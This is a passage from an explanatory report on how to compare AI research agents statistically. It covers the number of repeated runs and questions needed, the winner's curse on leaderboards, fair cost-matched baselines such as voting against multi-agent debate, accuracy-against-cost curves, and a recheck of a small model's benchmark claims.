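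Repeated attempts narrow the interval much more for a comparison than for a single score. Suppose both agents have GPT-5's variances on GAIA Level 3 (*B* = 0.160 and *W* = 0.094), and their chances of success have a correlation of 0.8. *D* is then 0.064, and with one attempt each the total variance per question is 0.064 + 0.094 + 0.094 = 0.252. With ten attempts each, the total falls to 0.083, which narrows the interval by 43%. For GPT-5's own score, even unlimited attempts would narrow the interval by only about 21%.

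Wang found that luck was usually the larger part of the error in paired comparisons, especially between similar models. When two versions of a coding agent came from the same starting model, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the standard error from luck. A team testing a small change to its own agent can therefore usually reduce the larger part of the error by running the test again.

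Averaging over enough attempts can reveal very small differences between agents, including ones that don't matter. For example, it could show that one agent is right 61% of the time and another 60%. *DRBENCHER* instead takes the majority verdict of three runs on each question, which measures something other than average accuracy. In an example from Wang, one model has a 60% chance of success on every question and another has 90%. A majority vote over enough attempts would bring both scores to nearly 100%, hiding the difference.

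### How many runs to plan on a fixed set of questions

Before testing, a team can calculate how many runs it needs to detect a gain of a given size. The number depends on the power it wants, which is the chance of getting a significant result if the gain is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for a fixed benchmark. If scores from single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of *r* runs has a variance of σ²/*r*, and the gap between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*r*). The measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*r*) and solving for *r* gives

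*r* = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)².

Their coding agents had a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks. To detect a 2-point gain, *r* is 2 × (2.80 × 1.5/2)² = 8.8, so each agent needs 9 runs. Detecting a 1-point gain takes four times as many, or 36 runs. A 5-point gain takes 2 runs and a 10-point gain takes 1, although a team with a single run has to take σ from earlier results.

Smaller benchmarks need more runs because their scores vary more from run to run. GPT-5's standard deviation on the 26 questions of GAIA Level 3 was about 6 points, so detecting a 2-point gain over a similar agent would take about 140 runs of each agent.

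These runs establish only which agent is better on the questions in the test.

### How many questions to plan for a wider claim

To show that an agent is better on questions of this kind, a team has to allow for the choice of questions as well as luck. Miller's formula gives the number of questions required:

*n* = 2.80² × (*D* + *W*_A/*K*_A + *W*_B/*K*_B) / Δ²,

where *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of attempts each agent makes at a question. The part in brackets is the variance of the paired difference, and the table shows how much the answer depends on it.

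| Variance of the paired difference | Questions to detect a 3-point gap | Questions to detect a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 727 | 66 |
| 1/9 (Miller's example) | 969 | 88 |
| About 0.20 (one attempt each, disagreeing on 20% of questions) | 1,737 | 150 |
| About 0.37 (implied by the GAIA estimate of Srinivasan and Menzies) | About 3,200 | About 290 |

Miller concludes from the figure of 969 that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. The example assumes that chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5, and that luck plays no part. Under these assumptions, the variance is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, not the 1/9 used to get 969, so 727 questions would be enough. The recommendation is still sensible, but probably too low for research agents, because luck clearly affects their results.

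More attempts at each question can partly make up for having fewer questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one attempt to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But if *D* is 1/12, 500 questions aren't enough to reliably detect a gap under 3.6 points, however many times the agents run.

The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated, so more questions are needed when some share a source. Qiu's estimates from earlier results can help show how many more. On SWE-bench Verified, results from ten earlier coding agents predicted how much a typical new agent's score would vary when all the tasks came from a few software projects. With two or more projects, the median prediction was within 3%.

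### What choosing the best result does to a score

The calculations so far apply when a team planned one comparison and reported it. If the team instead reports the best of several results, that score will usually be too high, because the best result tends to be a lucky one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

If ten equally good agents have scores that vary around the same accuracy in a bell curve, the highest score will be 1.54 standard deviations above that accuracy on average. The table gives this figure for other numbers of agents and converts it to points for two cases. In the first, a team runs the same agent repeatedly on 500 tasks, and its scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In the second, different but equally good agents each try the same 100 questions once, and any two disagree on 20% of the questions.

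| Results to choose from | Standard deviations above the true accuracy | Same agent, 500 tasks | Different agents, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 | 7.9 |

Real runs fit this well. The best of Qwen3-32B's ten runs in the R2E-Gym harness was 2.5 points above their average.

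The last column uses a standard deviation of 3.2 points, although a score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.9. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of tools that automatically choose machine-learning models, explains why the full standard error is too large here. Only the part of the error that differs between agents affects which one finishes ahead, and an easy set of questions raises every agent's score together.

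Tuning a harness on the test questions has the same effect. Each new prompt, step limit or retry rule is another candidate. If a team tries 40 and keeps the best, the gain in score is partly real improvement and partly luck, and the part due to luck disappears on new questions. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) cites earlier work that found this kind of overfitting when researchers used the same benchmark to improve a harness and to report its score.

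Choosing also undermines significance tests. If a team compares ten variants with an equally good baseline, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will appear significantly better, compared with 2.5% for a single variant. Picking a favourable subset can be worse. If a benchmark has ten separate subject categories and two agents are equally good in all of them, the chance that a given agent looks significantly better in at least one category is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%.

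The winner's curse also affects leaderboards, because they pick a winner from many entries. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated its size on 14 benchmarks. The leading score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than one point on seven benchmarks. The two largest errors, 3.86 and 3.07 points, were both on sets of 50 tasks.

Two agents shared the lead on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, a score that Xu and colleagues estimate is 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues place 13 of the 173 entries in a leading group whose order can't be determined from the data.

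### Held-out questions, declared plans and corrections

The most reliable remedy is to choose an agent using one set of questions and report its score on another. Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, 200 times. On average across the benchmarks, the agent that led on one half scored 2.4 points lower on the other.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that splitting the data removes the winner's curse but leaves less data for each step, so the interval is wider and the team is less likely to pick the best candidate. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision.

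Research agent benchmarks are often too small to split comfortably into separate sets for development, selection and final testing. *VeRO* (2026), which studies agents that improve other agents, kept 100 of one benchmark's 198 questions for the final test. The team used the other 98 both to develop new versions and to choose the best one. The paper acknowledges that this risks overfitting. The final test is still fair because its questions were kept separate, but the team may have picked the wrong version.

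A very small held-out set gives almost no evidence that one agent is better than another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that an improved agent gained 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, and argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of only two cases. Even if the new version solved every case that the old one had solved, McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of 0.5. The paper is more cautious about its other held-out sets, which have only four to eight cases.

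Held-out questions also become a less reliable test with repeated use. If a team checks every new version against them and keeps those that pass, it is using the held-out set to choose versions too. *Regimes* notes this problem in its own results, although few of its candidates reached the held-out check.

A team can limit its choices by writing down its plan before the test. The plan should give the questions, the number of runs, the harness settings, how failed attempts will be treated and which comparison matters most. The team can still explore other results afterwards, as long as it labels them as exploratory and says how many variants it tried.

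A team that plans many comparisons can set a stricter threshold for each one. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair of the 35 sets of GAIA results takes 595 tests, so each would need a *p*-value below 0.00008. That raises the minimum number of disagreements needed for significance from 6 to 15, or 9.1 points.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of findings that are false to 5%, rather than the chance of even one false finding. It sorts the *p*-values of all *m* comparisons from smallest to largest and finds the last position *k* where the *p*-value is no larger than 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The comparisons up to and including that position count as significant. On GAIA, Srinivasan and Menzies could not separate 31% of pairs without correction, 32% with Benjamini–Hochberg and 52% with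 Bonferroni.

Neither correction lowers the winner's inflated score. Xu and colleagues correct it with a form of bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks (268 out of 500 for SWE-bench Verified), rank the agents on it, and measure how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then average this excess, scale it down to the benchmark's full size, and subtract the result from the winner's score. In the split-half test, the correction reduced the average error from 2.4 points to 0.7. But it can overcorrect, and it doesn't account for luck on repeated attempts or for runs that a team never published.

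### What repeated runs cost

The main objection is that agents are expensive to run. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one GAIA run with a leading model can cost $2,829 before any discount for repeated text. At that price, nine runs each of two agents would cost about $51,000. Detecting a 2-point gain on GAIA would take more than nine runs per agent, since it has only a third as many questions as SWE-bench Verified.

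Most runs are much cheaper. Kapoor and Stroebl paid about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. Five attempts at each of the 40 construction-finance tasks in *CFAgentBench* (2026) cost under $3 in total with open models and would cost an estimated $57 with Claude Opus 4.8.

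Some published costs are also wrong, although the typical one was accurate. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs from the number of tokens each agent used and found one that was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the software had counted stored text twice.

These costs multiply during development. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one run on SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars with a leading model, and that a team may need dozens of runs while building an agent. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 hours of GPU time for the 80 runs they hosted themselves, or about 44 hours per run. They acknowledge that this is a real obstacle for academic groups, but argue that decisions based on unreliable scores cost more in the long term.

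That reply is convincing for a company about to build a product around an agent, but less so for a small research group that doesn't have the money. Such a group can still report one or two runs honestly if it gives the paired interval and says that a small gain remains uncertain. It can also publish the mark for every question, which costs nothing and lets others make paired comparisons without running the agent again.

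A team choosing among many agents can save money by dropping weak ones early. In each round of successive halving, the agents get equal shares of the budget, the lower-scoring half drops out, and the rest continue with new questions. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed this method on the records of 34 coding agents, where testing every agent on every task cost $5,400. The method cost about $354, and 80% of the time it picked an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one.

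This is a much easier goal than finding the best agent, because the benchmark had only 48 tasks and could not distinguish many of the agents. Even with a quarter of the full budget, the method picked the top-scoring affordable agent only about 60% of the time. The replay also assumed that the team knew the cost of each attempt in advance. Because the final agent was selected over several rounds, its score in those rounds is likely to be too high, so the team should keep some money to test it on new questions.

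## What makes a baseline a fair one

A team can measure the gap between two agents accurately and still misread it, because the gap depends on the baseline the team chose. On BrowseComp, a group of Claude Mythos 5 agents scored 5.3 points higher than a single agent making one attempt. The gain may have come from the group's extra searching and reasoning rather than from the agents helping one another. A single agent that tried each question five times and gave its most common answer might have scored just as high.

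"Better than one attempt" and "better than the same money spent on repeated attempts" are different claims, and each needs its own baseline.

### What has to be equal

Two research agents can differ in many ways besides the one a team wants to test. Every comparison needs the same questions, labels and grader. What else must be equal depends on the claim:

| What can differ | Claim about the model | Claim about the harness | Claim about the whole product |
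|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and effort setting | Under test | Equal | Free to differ |
| Harness | Equal, and no better suited to one model | Under test | Free to differ |
| Search tool and documents | Equal | Equal | Free to differ, but tested on the same dates |
| Step and time limits | Equal | Equal | Equal waiting time, or stated |
| Tokens and money | Equal money | At least as much for the baseline | Equal price, or stated |
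| Attempts per question | Equal | Equal, or a vote at equal cost | Whatever one request gives a user |
| Tuning effort | Equal | Equal | Free to differ, but never on the test questions |

Money is a better measure than tokens for comparing models, because models divide text into tokens differently and their prices differ.

Giving two models the same harness doesn't always make the comparison fair, because the gap between them can depend on the harness. In coding experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in one harness and by half a point in the other. To compare the models themselves, researchers should test them in more than one harness or spend the same effort adapting a harness to each.

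A contest can isolate parts of a harness by controlling what entrants may change. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on industrial maintenance tasks in which every entry used the same model, LLaMA-3-70B. Entrants could change only how the agent planned its work in one track, and only how it carried out a fixed plan in the other. Each team had at most 50 submissions, which limited tuning on the public tasks. Even so, the public scores of the 13 teams in the execution track didn't predict their scores on hidden tasks (correlation −0.13). With only 11 tasks in each set, chance could have hidden a moderate relationship.

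Tuning effort is the hardest of these differences to measure. It often favours the new system, whose developers may have spent months improving it and an afternoon setting up the baseline, but it can also favour the baseline. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared single agents with three-agent systems on customer-service tasks, and the three-agent systems scored 28 points lower on average. But the agent that did the planning never saw the descriptions of the tools, and when it ordered a change to data, the agent that used the tools carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it. The result is therefore good evidence against the system they built but much weaker evidence against multi-agent systems in general.

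### Six resources and four kinds of baseline

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out a method for checking whether a multi-agent system gains from its design or just from using more resources. It asks researchers to record six resources for both systems:

- thinking tokens, which a model writes as reasoning before its answer;
- total tokens, including everything the models read;
- money;
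- time;
- independent samples, meaning separate attempts that contribute to the final answer;
- calls to outside tools, such as search engines and programs that check answers.

Two different systems can rarely match on all six, so researchers should decide which resources to match before they see the results.

Whether a comparison matches total tokens or only written tokens can affect which system looks better. In a pilot by Yang and Shi, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Several agents would each have to read many of the same instructions, so matching total tokens would mostly penalise the multi-agent system for this repetition. Yang and Shi therefore set a limit on the tokens each system wrote, shared by all its agents. That is reasonable for studying how agents use their reasoning, but a customer who pays for every token read would also want to know the total cost.

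PACE divides baselines into four types:

- **Single pass.** The model answers once.
- **Repeated sampling.** The model makes several independent attempts, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote picks the answer. The researchers don't match tokens or money.
- **Matched budget.** Both systems have the same limit on at least one resource.
- **Cost curve.** The researchers measure the baseline at many budgets and compare its accuracy at the new system's cost.

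Comparing a group of agents with a single pass doesn't show whether any benefit comes from the agents working together or from the extra attempts. A baseline that uses repeated sampling can separate these effects, but only if it gets enough of the relevant resource.

Under PACE's central rule, a gain counts only against a baseline that had at least as much of the matched resources. A baseline that had no more can rule a gain out if it does at least as well. Suppose a multi-agent system scores 60% at $2 per question, and the baseline is a vote over repeated attempts by one agent:

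- If the vote costs $1 and scores 61%, it rules out a gain from the multi-agent design, because a cheaper method did better.
- If the vote costs $1 and scores 55%, the result is undecided, because the vote might have reached 60% with another dollar.
- If the vote costs $2.50 and scores 55%, the multi-agent system has a gain over the vote.

The usual margins of error apply to all three conclusions.

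Equal numbers of agents and samples don't mean equal cost. Suppose *K* agents debate a question for *T* rounds, and in every round after the first, each agent reads the others' latest answers. Let *r* be the answer's share of the tokens in a single attempt. The debate then uses as many tokens as this number of independent attempts:

*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*.

In a debate with five agents and three rounds, the agents make 15 attempts, each ending in an answer. Each agent also reads four answers in both the second and third rounds, for a total of 40. If an answer contains a quarter of the tokens in an attempt, reading those 40 uses as many tokens as 10 more attempts. The debate would then use as many tokens as 25 attempts, five times as many as a five-sample vote.

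### Gains that disappear against repeated sampling

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these distinctions to nine published studies. Five reported both a single pass and repeated sampling, which gave 318 comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 of these, but 53 of those gains (43%) disappeared when the baseline was repeated sampling.

Only 15 of the 53 apparent gains were statistically significant before the baseline changed, so many of them may have been due to chance. The audit also does not show that the other 70 gains came from agents working together, because the sampling baselines may have used fewer tokens.

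The 43% isn't an estimate for the whole field, because six of the nine studies were sceptical reviews of multi-agent systems and a single paper supplied 180 of the 516 multi-agent set-ups in the audit. Repeated sampling had a more consistent effect. It raised the single agent's accuracy in 64 of 72 combinations of study, benchmark and model, by an average of 3.6 points when each study counted equally.

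Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, provide a simple example. They tested two small models on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. Five copies of a model answered each question, read one another's answers and revised their own, before a final vote. The averages over both models and all seven benchmarks were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
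| Single attempt | 67.0% |
| Two rounds of debate | 71.5% |
| Vote over five answers, with no debate | 74.7% |

Debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single attempt, but a vote among the five answers the agents gave before debating scored 7.6 points higher than a single attempt. Debating therefore lowered the score by 3.1 points compared with the vote. The vote also used less of every resource, so by PACE's rule, this result rules out an average gain from debating on these tests.

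About two thirds of the 3.1-point loss comes from the arithmetic problems, where one model scored 99% by voting and 76% after debating. On the other six benchmarks, voting leads by only about one point, 71.4% to 70.3%. These results show that the debate wasn't worth the extra resources, but they don't show that debating usually makes answers worse.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which an agent treats the others' answers as votes and adds them to its own beliefs. Suppose each agent gives the correct answer 60% of the time. On average, 60% of the answers an agent reads are correct, so its expected accuracy stays at 60%, although individual agents may become more or less accurate. A majority vote over five independent answers is right 68% of the time if there is only one wrong alternative. The model assumes that agents can't recognise a correct argument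 when they read one. Choi and colleagues did improve debate by giving correct answers more influence.

Debate can also undermine the final vote by making the agents' answers more alike. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a small Llama model on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. After a debate, all five agents gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts. Debate scored 56.7%, while a vote over 16 independent attempts scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate.

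The experiment also included a placebo, in which the agents read answers to unrelated questions instead of one another's answers. They scored 55.0%, 1.7 points lower than in the real debate. So most of what the debate achieved didn't depend on what the agents told one another.

Most of this evidence comes from reasoning tests without web search, where every agent works from the same question. Agents that search can find different pages, and sharing those pages may help more than sharing opinions. Voting may also work differently for search agents. In Mehta's experiment with them, taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) is more relevant to research agents because it tests a search agent on BrowseComp and compares it mainly with several attempts run in parallel.

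### Single and multi-agent systems with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single-agent and multi-agent systems on questions that require combining several facts. They used FRAMES and the hardest questions from a similar benchmark, MuSiQue, but gave the models no search tools. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, which ranged from 100 to 10,000 per question. The single agent could use all the tokens itself, while the multi-agent systems divided them among their agents.

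At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% over four models and both benchmarks. The best of five multi-agent designs, a debate, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens the gap almost closed, with the single agent at 42.6% and two multi-agent designs at 42.3% and 42.0%.

Tran and Kiela argue that passing messages between agents can lose information but can't add any. In the example of Ilse Marn, the invented botanist, one agent's summary of her obituary can't contain more evidence about her than the obituary does. A single agent that reads the obituary therefore has at least as much information as an agent that reads only the summary.

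The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of what it reads. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text they gave one model. They compared a single agent with a sequential system, in which each agent handles one step and passes on its result. The single agent scored higher when 30% of the tokens were hidden (23.4% to 22.1%), but the sequential system scored higher when 70% were hidden (23.1% to 22.0%). These differences are small, though the crossover was clearer when they replaced tokens with random ones.

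The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES show that an equal limit doesn't guarantee equal use. The "ensemble" in the table makes several independent attempts, and a judge picks one of the answers. Google's count of thinking tokens is in brackets.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential system | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.8% (84) | 65.4% (281) | 40.7% (406) |
| 500 | 60.0% (494) | 66.0% (354) | 40.0% (408) |
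| 1,000 | 68.0% (807) | 67.0% (683) | 43.0% (587) |
| 10,000 | 69.2% (1,210) | 69.1% (2,152) | 71.9% (4,543) |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the sequential system appears to lead by 29 points, but it used more than three times as many thinking tokens as the single agent. With a limit of 10,000, the ensemble leads the single agent by 2.7 points but used almost four times as many. By PACE's rule, neither lead is evidence that the design improved the score. The sequential system's 6-point lead at 500 tokens is harder to dismiss, because Google counted fewer tokens for it than for the single agent.

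That count is unreliable. With a 10,000-token limit, Google reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on MuSiQue, but the visible reasoning was only about 359 tokens. The higher figure may include reasoning that Google doesn't show. In other cases the count was clearly too low. For the sequential system on FRAMES, with a 100-token limit, Google reported 73 tokens, although the visible reasoning was 527 words.

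Tran and Kiela compared systems by the budget requested for each one, because they couldn't control or verify how much each system used. They recommend that researchers disclose the discrepancy between requested and actual use. Researchers can also publish the length of the visible reasoning and the amount they paid.

Better instructions can make a single agent a stronger baseline. On MuSiQue, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent scored 41.9%. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list ambiguities and weigh different interpretations before answering, its score rose to 45.5%. It then trailed debate by only 1.5 points and used about half as many reported tokens.

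### When splitting the work helps

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, a 2025 account of the system behind Claude's research feature, argues that several agents help when the evidence exceeds one model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. For example, when asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided the companies among its agents and found the answers. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

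On Anthropic's internal test, a system in which Claude Opus 4 directed Claude Sonnet 4 agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. If that is the relative increase in a percentage score, the single agent scored at most 53%, because a higher score couldn't rise that much without passing 100%.

Anthropic attributes its multi-agent system's success mainly to using enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of BrowseComp results, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent* reports that the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The sceptical studies also find that extra computing explains much of the gain, but they and Anthropic disagree about whether one agent could have used the same tokens equally well.

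A single agent given a larger budget often can't make use of it. In the table above, the single Gemini agent used only 1,210 of its 10,000 thinking tokens. For research tasks, a fair single-agent baseline would therefore need a harness that lets the agent continue after its context fills, for example by summarising its history, as Pang and colleagues' harness does. A baseline that stops when its context is full would show that the task is too long for one context window, but not that it needs several agents.

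Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that the benefit of splitting work among agents varies greatly by task. They tested up to nine models on six benchmarks, using a single agent and four multi-agent designs. The table compares the single agent's average score on each benchmark with that of the best multi-agent design.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Difference (points) |
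|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (search) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer commands) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 |

The finance tasks are easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while another reads news about regulation and a third looks at operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the previous one. A single agent can look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns, so extra agents mostly add messages.

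Kim and colleagues gave the single agent and the multi-agent systems the same total number of steps, but estimate that the multi-agent systems used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Under PACE's rule, the gains are therefore undecided when usage is measured in tokens. The smaller gains could easily come from the extra tokens, from chance, or from picking the best of four designs. The 28-point gain on the finance tasks is much larger than the gains from repeated sampling in the other studies, so dividing the work probably helped there. Comparing the multi-agent systems with a vote over repeated single-agent attempts would test this directly.

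Kim and colleagues also propose a rule that extra agents usually stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls this a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. Mythos 5 is an apparent exception, since it scored 88.0% on BrowseComp with a single agent and 5.3 points more with multiple agents. The rule would still be right if the extra points came only from more searching.

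Splitting the evidence among agents can also create the problem that their cooperation then solves. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents a puzzle with four candidates. All five saw evidence that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw part of the evidence for the right one. These were the results:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 30 answers, each from part of the evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
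| Debate between agents with part of the evidence each | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Random guess | 25.0% | 0 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate does worse than guessing, and far worse than giving one agent all the evidence. But it beats the vote by 17 points at nearly the same cost, so a paper that reported only that baseline would seem to show strong support for cooperation. Splitting the evidence between agents makes sense only if one agent can't read it all or would take too long.

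### A ladder of baselines for a research agent

A team can find out where a research agent's gain comes from by testing a series of baselines, each of which adds one thing to the last. The scores and costs in this example are invented:

| System | Score | Cost per question | What the gap from the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 12% | $0.02 | – |
| Model with one search | 20% | $0.05 | Reading a set of search results |
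| Simple loop with the same tools | 48% | $0.50 | Choosing further searches in light of the results |
| Vote over four simple loops | 56% | $2.00 | Spending more on the same method |
| New agent | 60% | $2.00 | The design of the new harness |

If the team published only the scores of the new agent and the simple loop, readers would see a 12-point gain. Eight of those points come from spending four times as much, and only four from the new design. If the new agent and the vote disagreed on 20% of 200 questions, the 95% interval for the four-point gain would run from about −2 to 10 points. The team would have good evidence that its agent searches well, but not that its new harness is better than repeating the simple loop.

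Running the model without search mainly tests its memory. For the second baseline, the model should write one query, read a fixed number of results and answer. On questions where this baseline does as well as the full agent, finding the answer doesn't require long research.

Of all the baselines, the simple loop needs the most careful setup. It should have the same model, search tool, page reader and step limit as the new agent, along with a basic way to continue when its context fills up. If the new agent can open spreadsheets, the loop must be able to as well. In one comparison from the PACE audit, a multi-agent system scored 96.5% and its baseline scored 57.0%, but the two had different tools.

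The majority vote needs enough attempts to cost at least as much as the new agent. If the new agent costs $1.80 and a simple loop costs $0.50, four attempts, at $2.00 in total, are enough to support a claim of a gain. Before counting votes, the team should group different spellings of the same answer without looking at the label. For a list, the team can keep each item that appears in more than half of the attempts. Reports have no obvious majority answer, so PACE suggests using another model call to combine all the attempts into one answer.

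Voting can work well even when an agent is usually wrong, as long as it doesn't keep making the same mistake. Suppose it has a 40% chance of finding the botanist's name, and its wrong answers are all different. There is a 66% chance that at least two of five attempts find the right name, which is enough to win the vote. The team should not replace the vote with pass@5, which counts a success if any of the five attempts is right, because a user has no answer key to identify the correct attempt.

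Comparing an agent with a skilled person helps readers judge how hard the questions are and whether the agent would be useful, though it doesn't isolate the effect of any part of the agent. The comparison means little without a time limit, because someone who gives up after ten minutes will solve fewer questions than someone who searches all afternoon. In the study by Fan and colleagues, people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, and how that compares with an agent's 88% depends on how long they had.

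A report on a human baseline should also describe the testers' experience, the tools they could use and how the team counted questions they gave up on. The person who wrote a question can't be its human baseline, because they already know the answer. If the testers record when they find each answer, the team can use a single study to report the share of questions solved within 10 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours.

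### Accuracy against cost

A team with a single baseline still has to choose a budget, and it could choose the one that makes its own agent look best. A curve of accuracy against cost avoids this by showing each system at many budgets. The team plots the average cost per question along the bottom and accuracy up the side. It can then compare how accurate the systems are at the same cost and how much each one costs to reach the same accuracy.

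With repeated sampling, a team can plot the baseline's whole curve from one set of attempts. Suppose the simple loop has made 16 attempts at each question. For each *k* from 1 to 16, a program draws many groups of *k* attempts, takes the vote in each group and averages the accuracy across groups. The cost at each point is *k* times the average cost of an attempt.

The baseline curve has to extend at least to the amount of compute the new agent uses. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on MMLU-Pro, the debate used as many tokens as about 22 attempts, but the original curve stopped at 16. Extending it to 24 attempts increased the vote's lead over the debate from 1.5 to 2.6 points.

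Choosing a better model can matter more than adding agents or tokens. *AgentBalance* (Cai, Ning and Liu, 2025) found that changing the models in a multi-agent system affected the trade-off between cost and performance more than changing how the agents communicated. In Anthropic's tests, as The Decoder reports, upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. A multi-agent system built on an older model should therefore also be compared with a single agent that uses the best model available at the same price.

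Results for one company's models may not hold for another's. Kim and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost and found that OpenAI's models gained from some of the more expensive multi-agent designs, Google's gained little, and Anthropic's varied more and sometimes did worse.

Prices change, so a team should also publish the number of tokens read and written, the number of tool calls and the date of the prices it used. It should plot a separate curve for time, because five agents working in parallel may cost as much as five attempts in a row but finish in a fifth of the time. That can be a good reason to use them even if accuracy is the same.

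A curve of accuracy against token use also shows when a system uses more tokens without being more accurate. When Yang and Shi removed the budget limit from their three-agent system, it at best equalled the single agent's accuracy, and its median token use was 5.5 times as high.

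## Published results reread with their uncertainty

A reader can check many published comparisons using only the two scores and the number of questions. A paired comparison would be better, but it needs each agent's mark on every question, and papers usually print only totals. That leaves the unpaired method, which treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. If two agents score *a* and *b* on *n* questions each, the gap between them has a 95% margin of

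1.96 × √[(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) / *n*].

A gap larger than this margin is unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller gap might still be significant in a paired test, where the margin would be about 30% narrower by Wang's rule of thumb.

### A small model against commercial ones

Pang and colleagues trained Glasseeker-9B, a research agent with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their abstract claims that it "outperforms frontier proprietary agents across almost all deep research benchmarks". On BrowseComp it scored 61.6%, compared with 59.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. With 1,266 questions, the margin is

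1.96 × √[(0.616 × 0.384 + 0.592 × 0.408) / 1,266] = 3.8 points.

The interval for the 2.4-point lead runs from −1.4 to 6.2, which includes zero. A paired comparison would have a margin of roughly 2.7 points, so it probably wouldn't establish the lead either. The table gives the same calculation for other comparisons.

| Benchmark | Questions | Glasseeker-9B | Other model | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Verdict |
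|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 61.6% | Gemini 3 Pro, 59.2% | +2.4 | −1.4 to 6.2 | Unresolved |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 61.6% | Qwen3.6-27B, 52.0% | +9.6 | 5.8 to 13.4 | Glasseeker ahead |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 61.6% | GPT-5.2, 65.8% | −4.2 | −7.9 to −0.5 | GPT-5.2 ahead |
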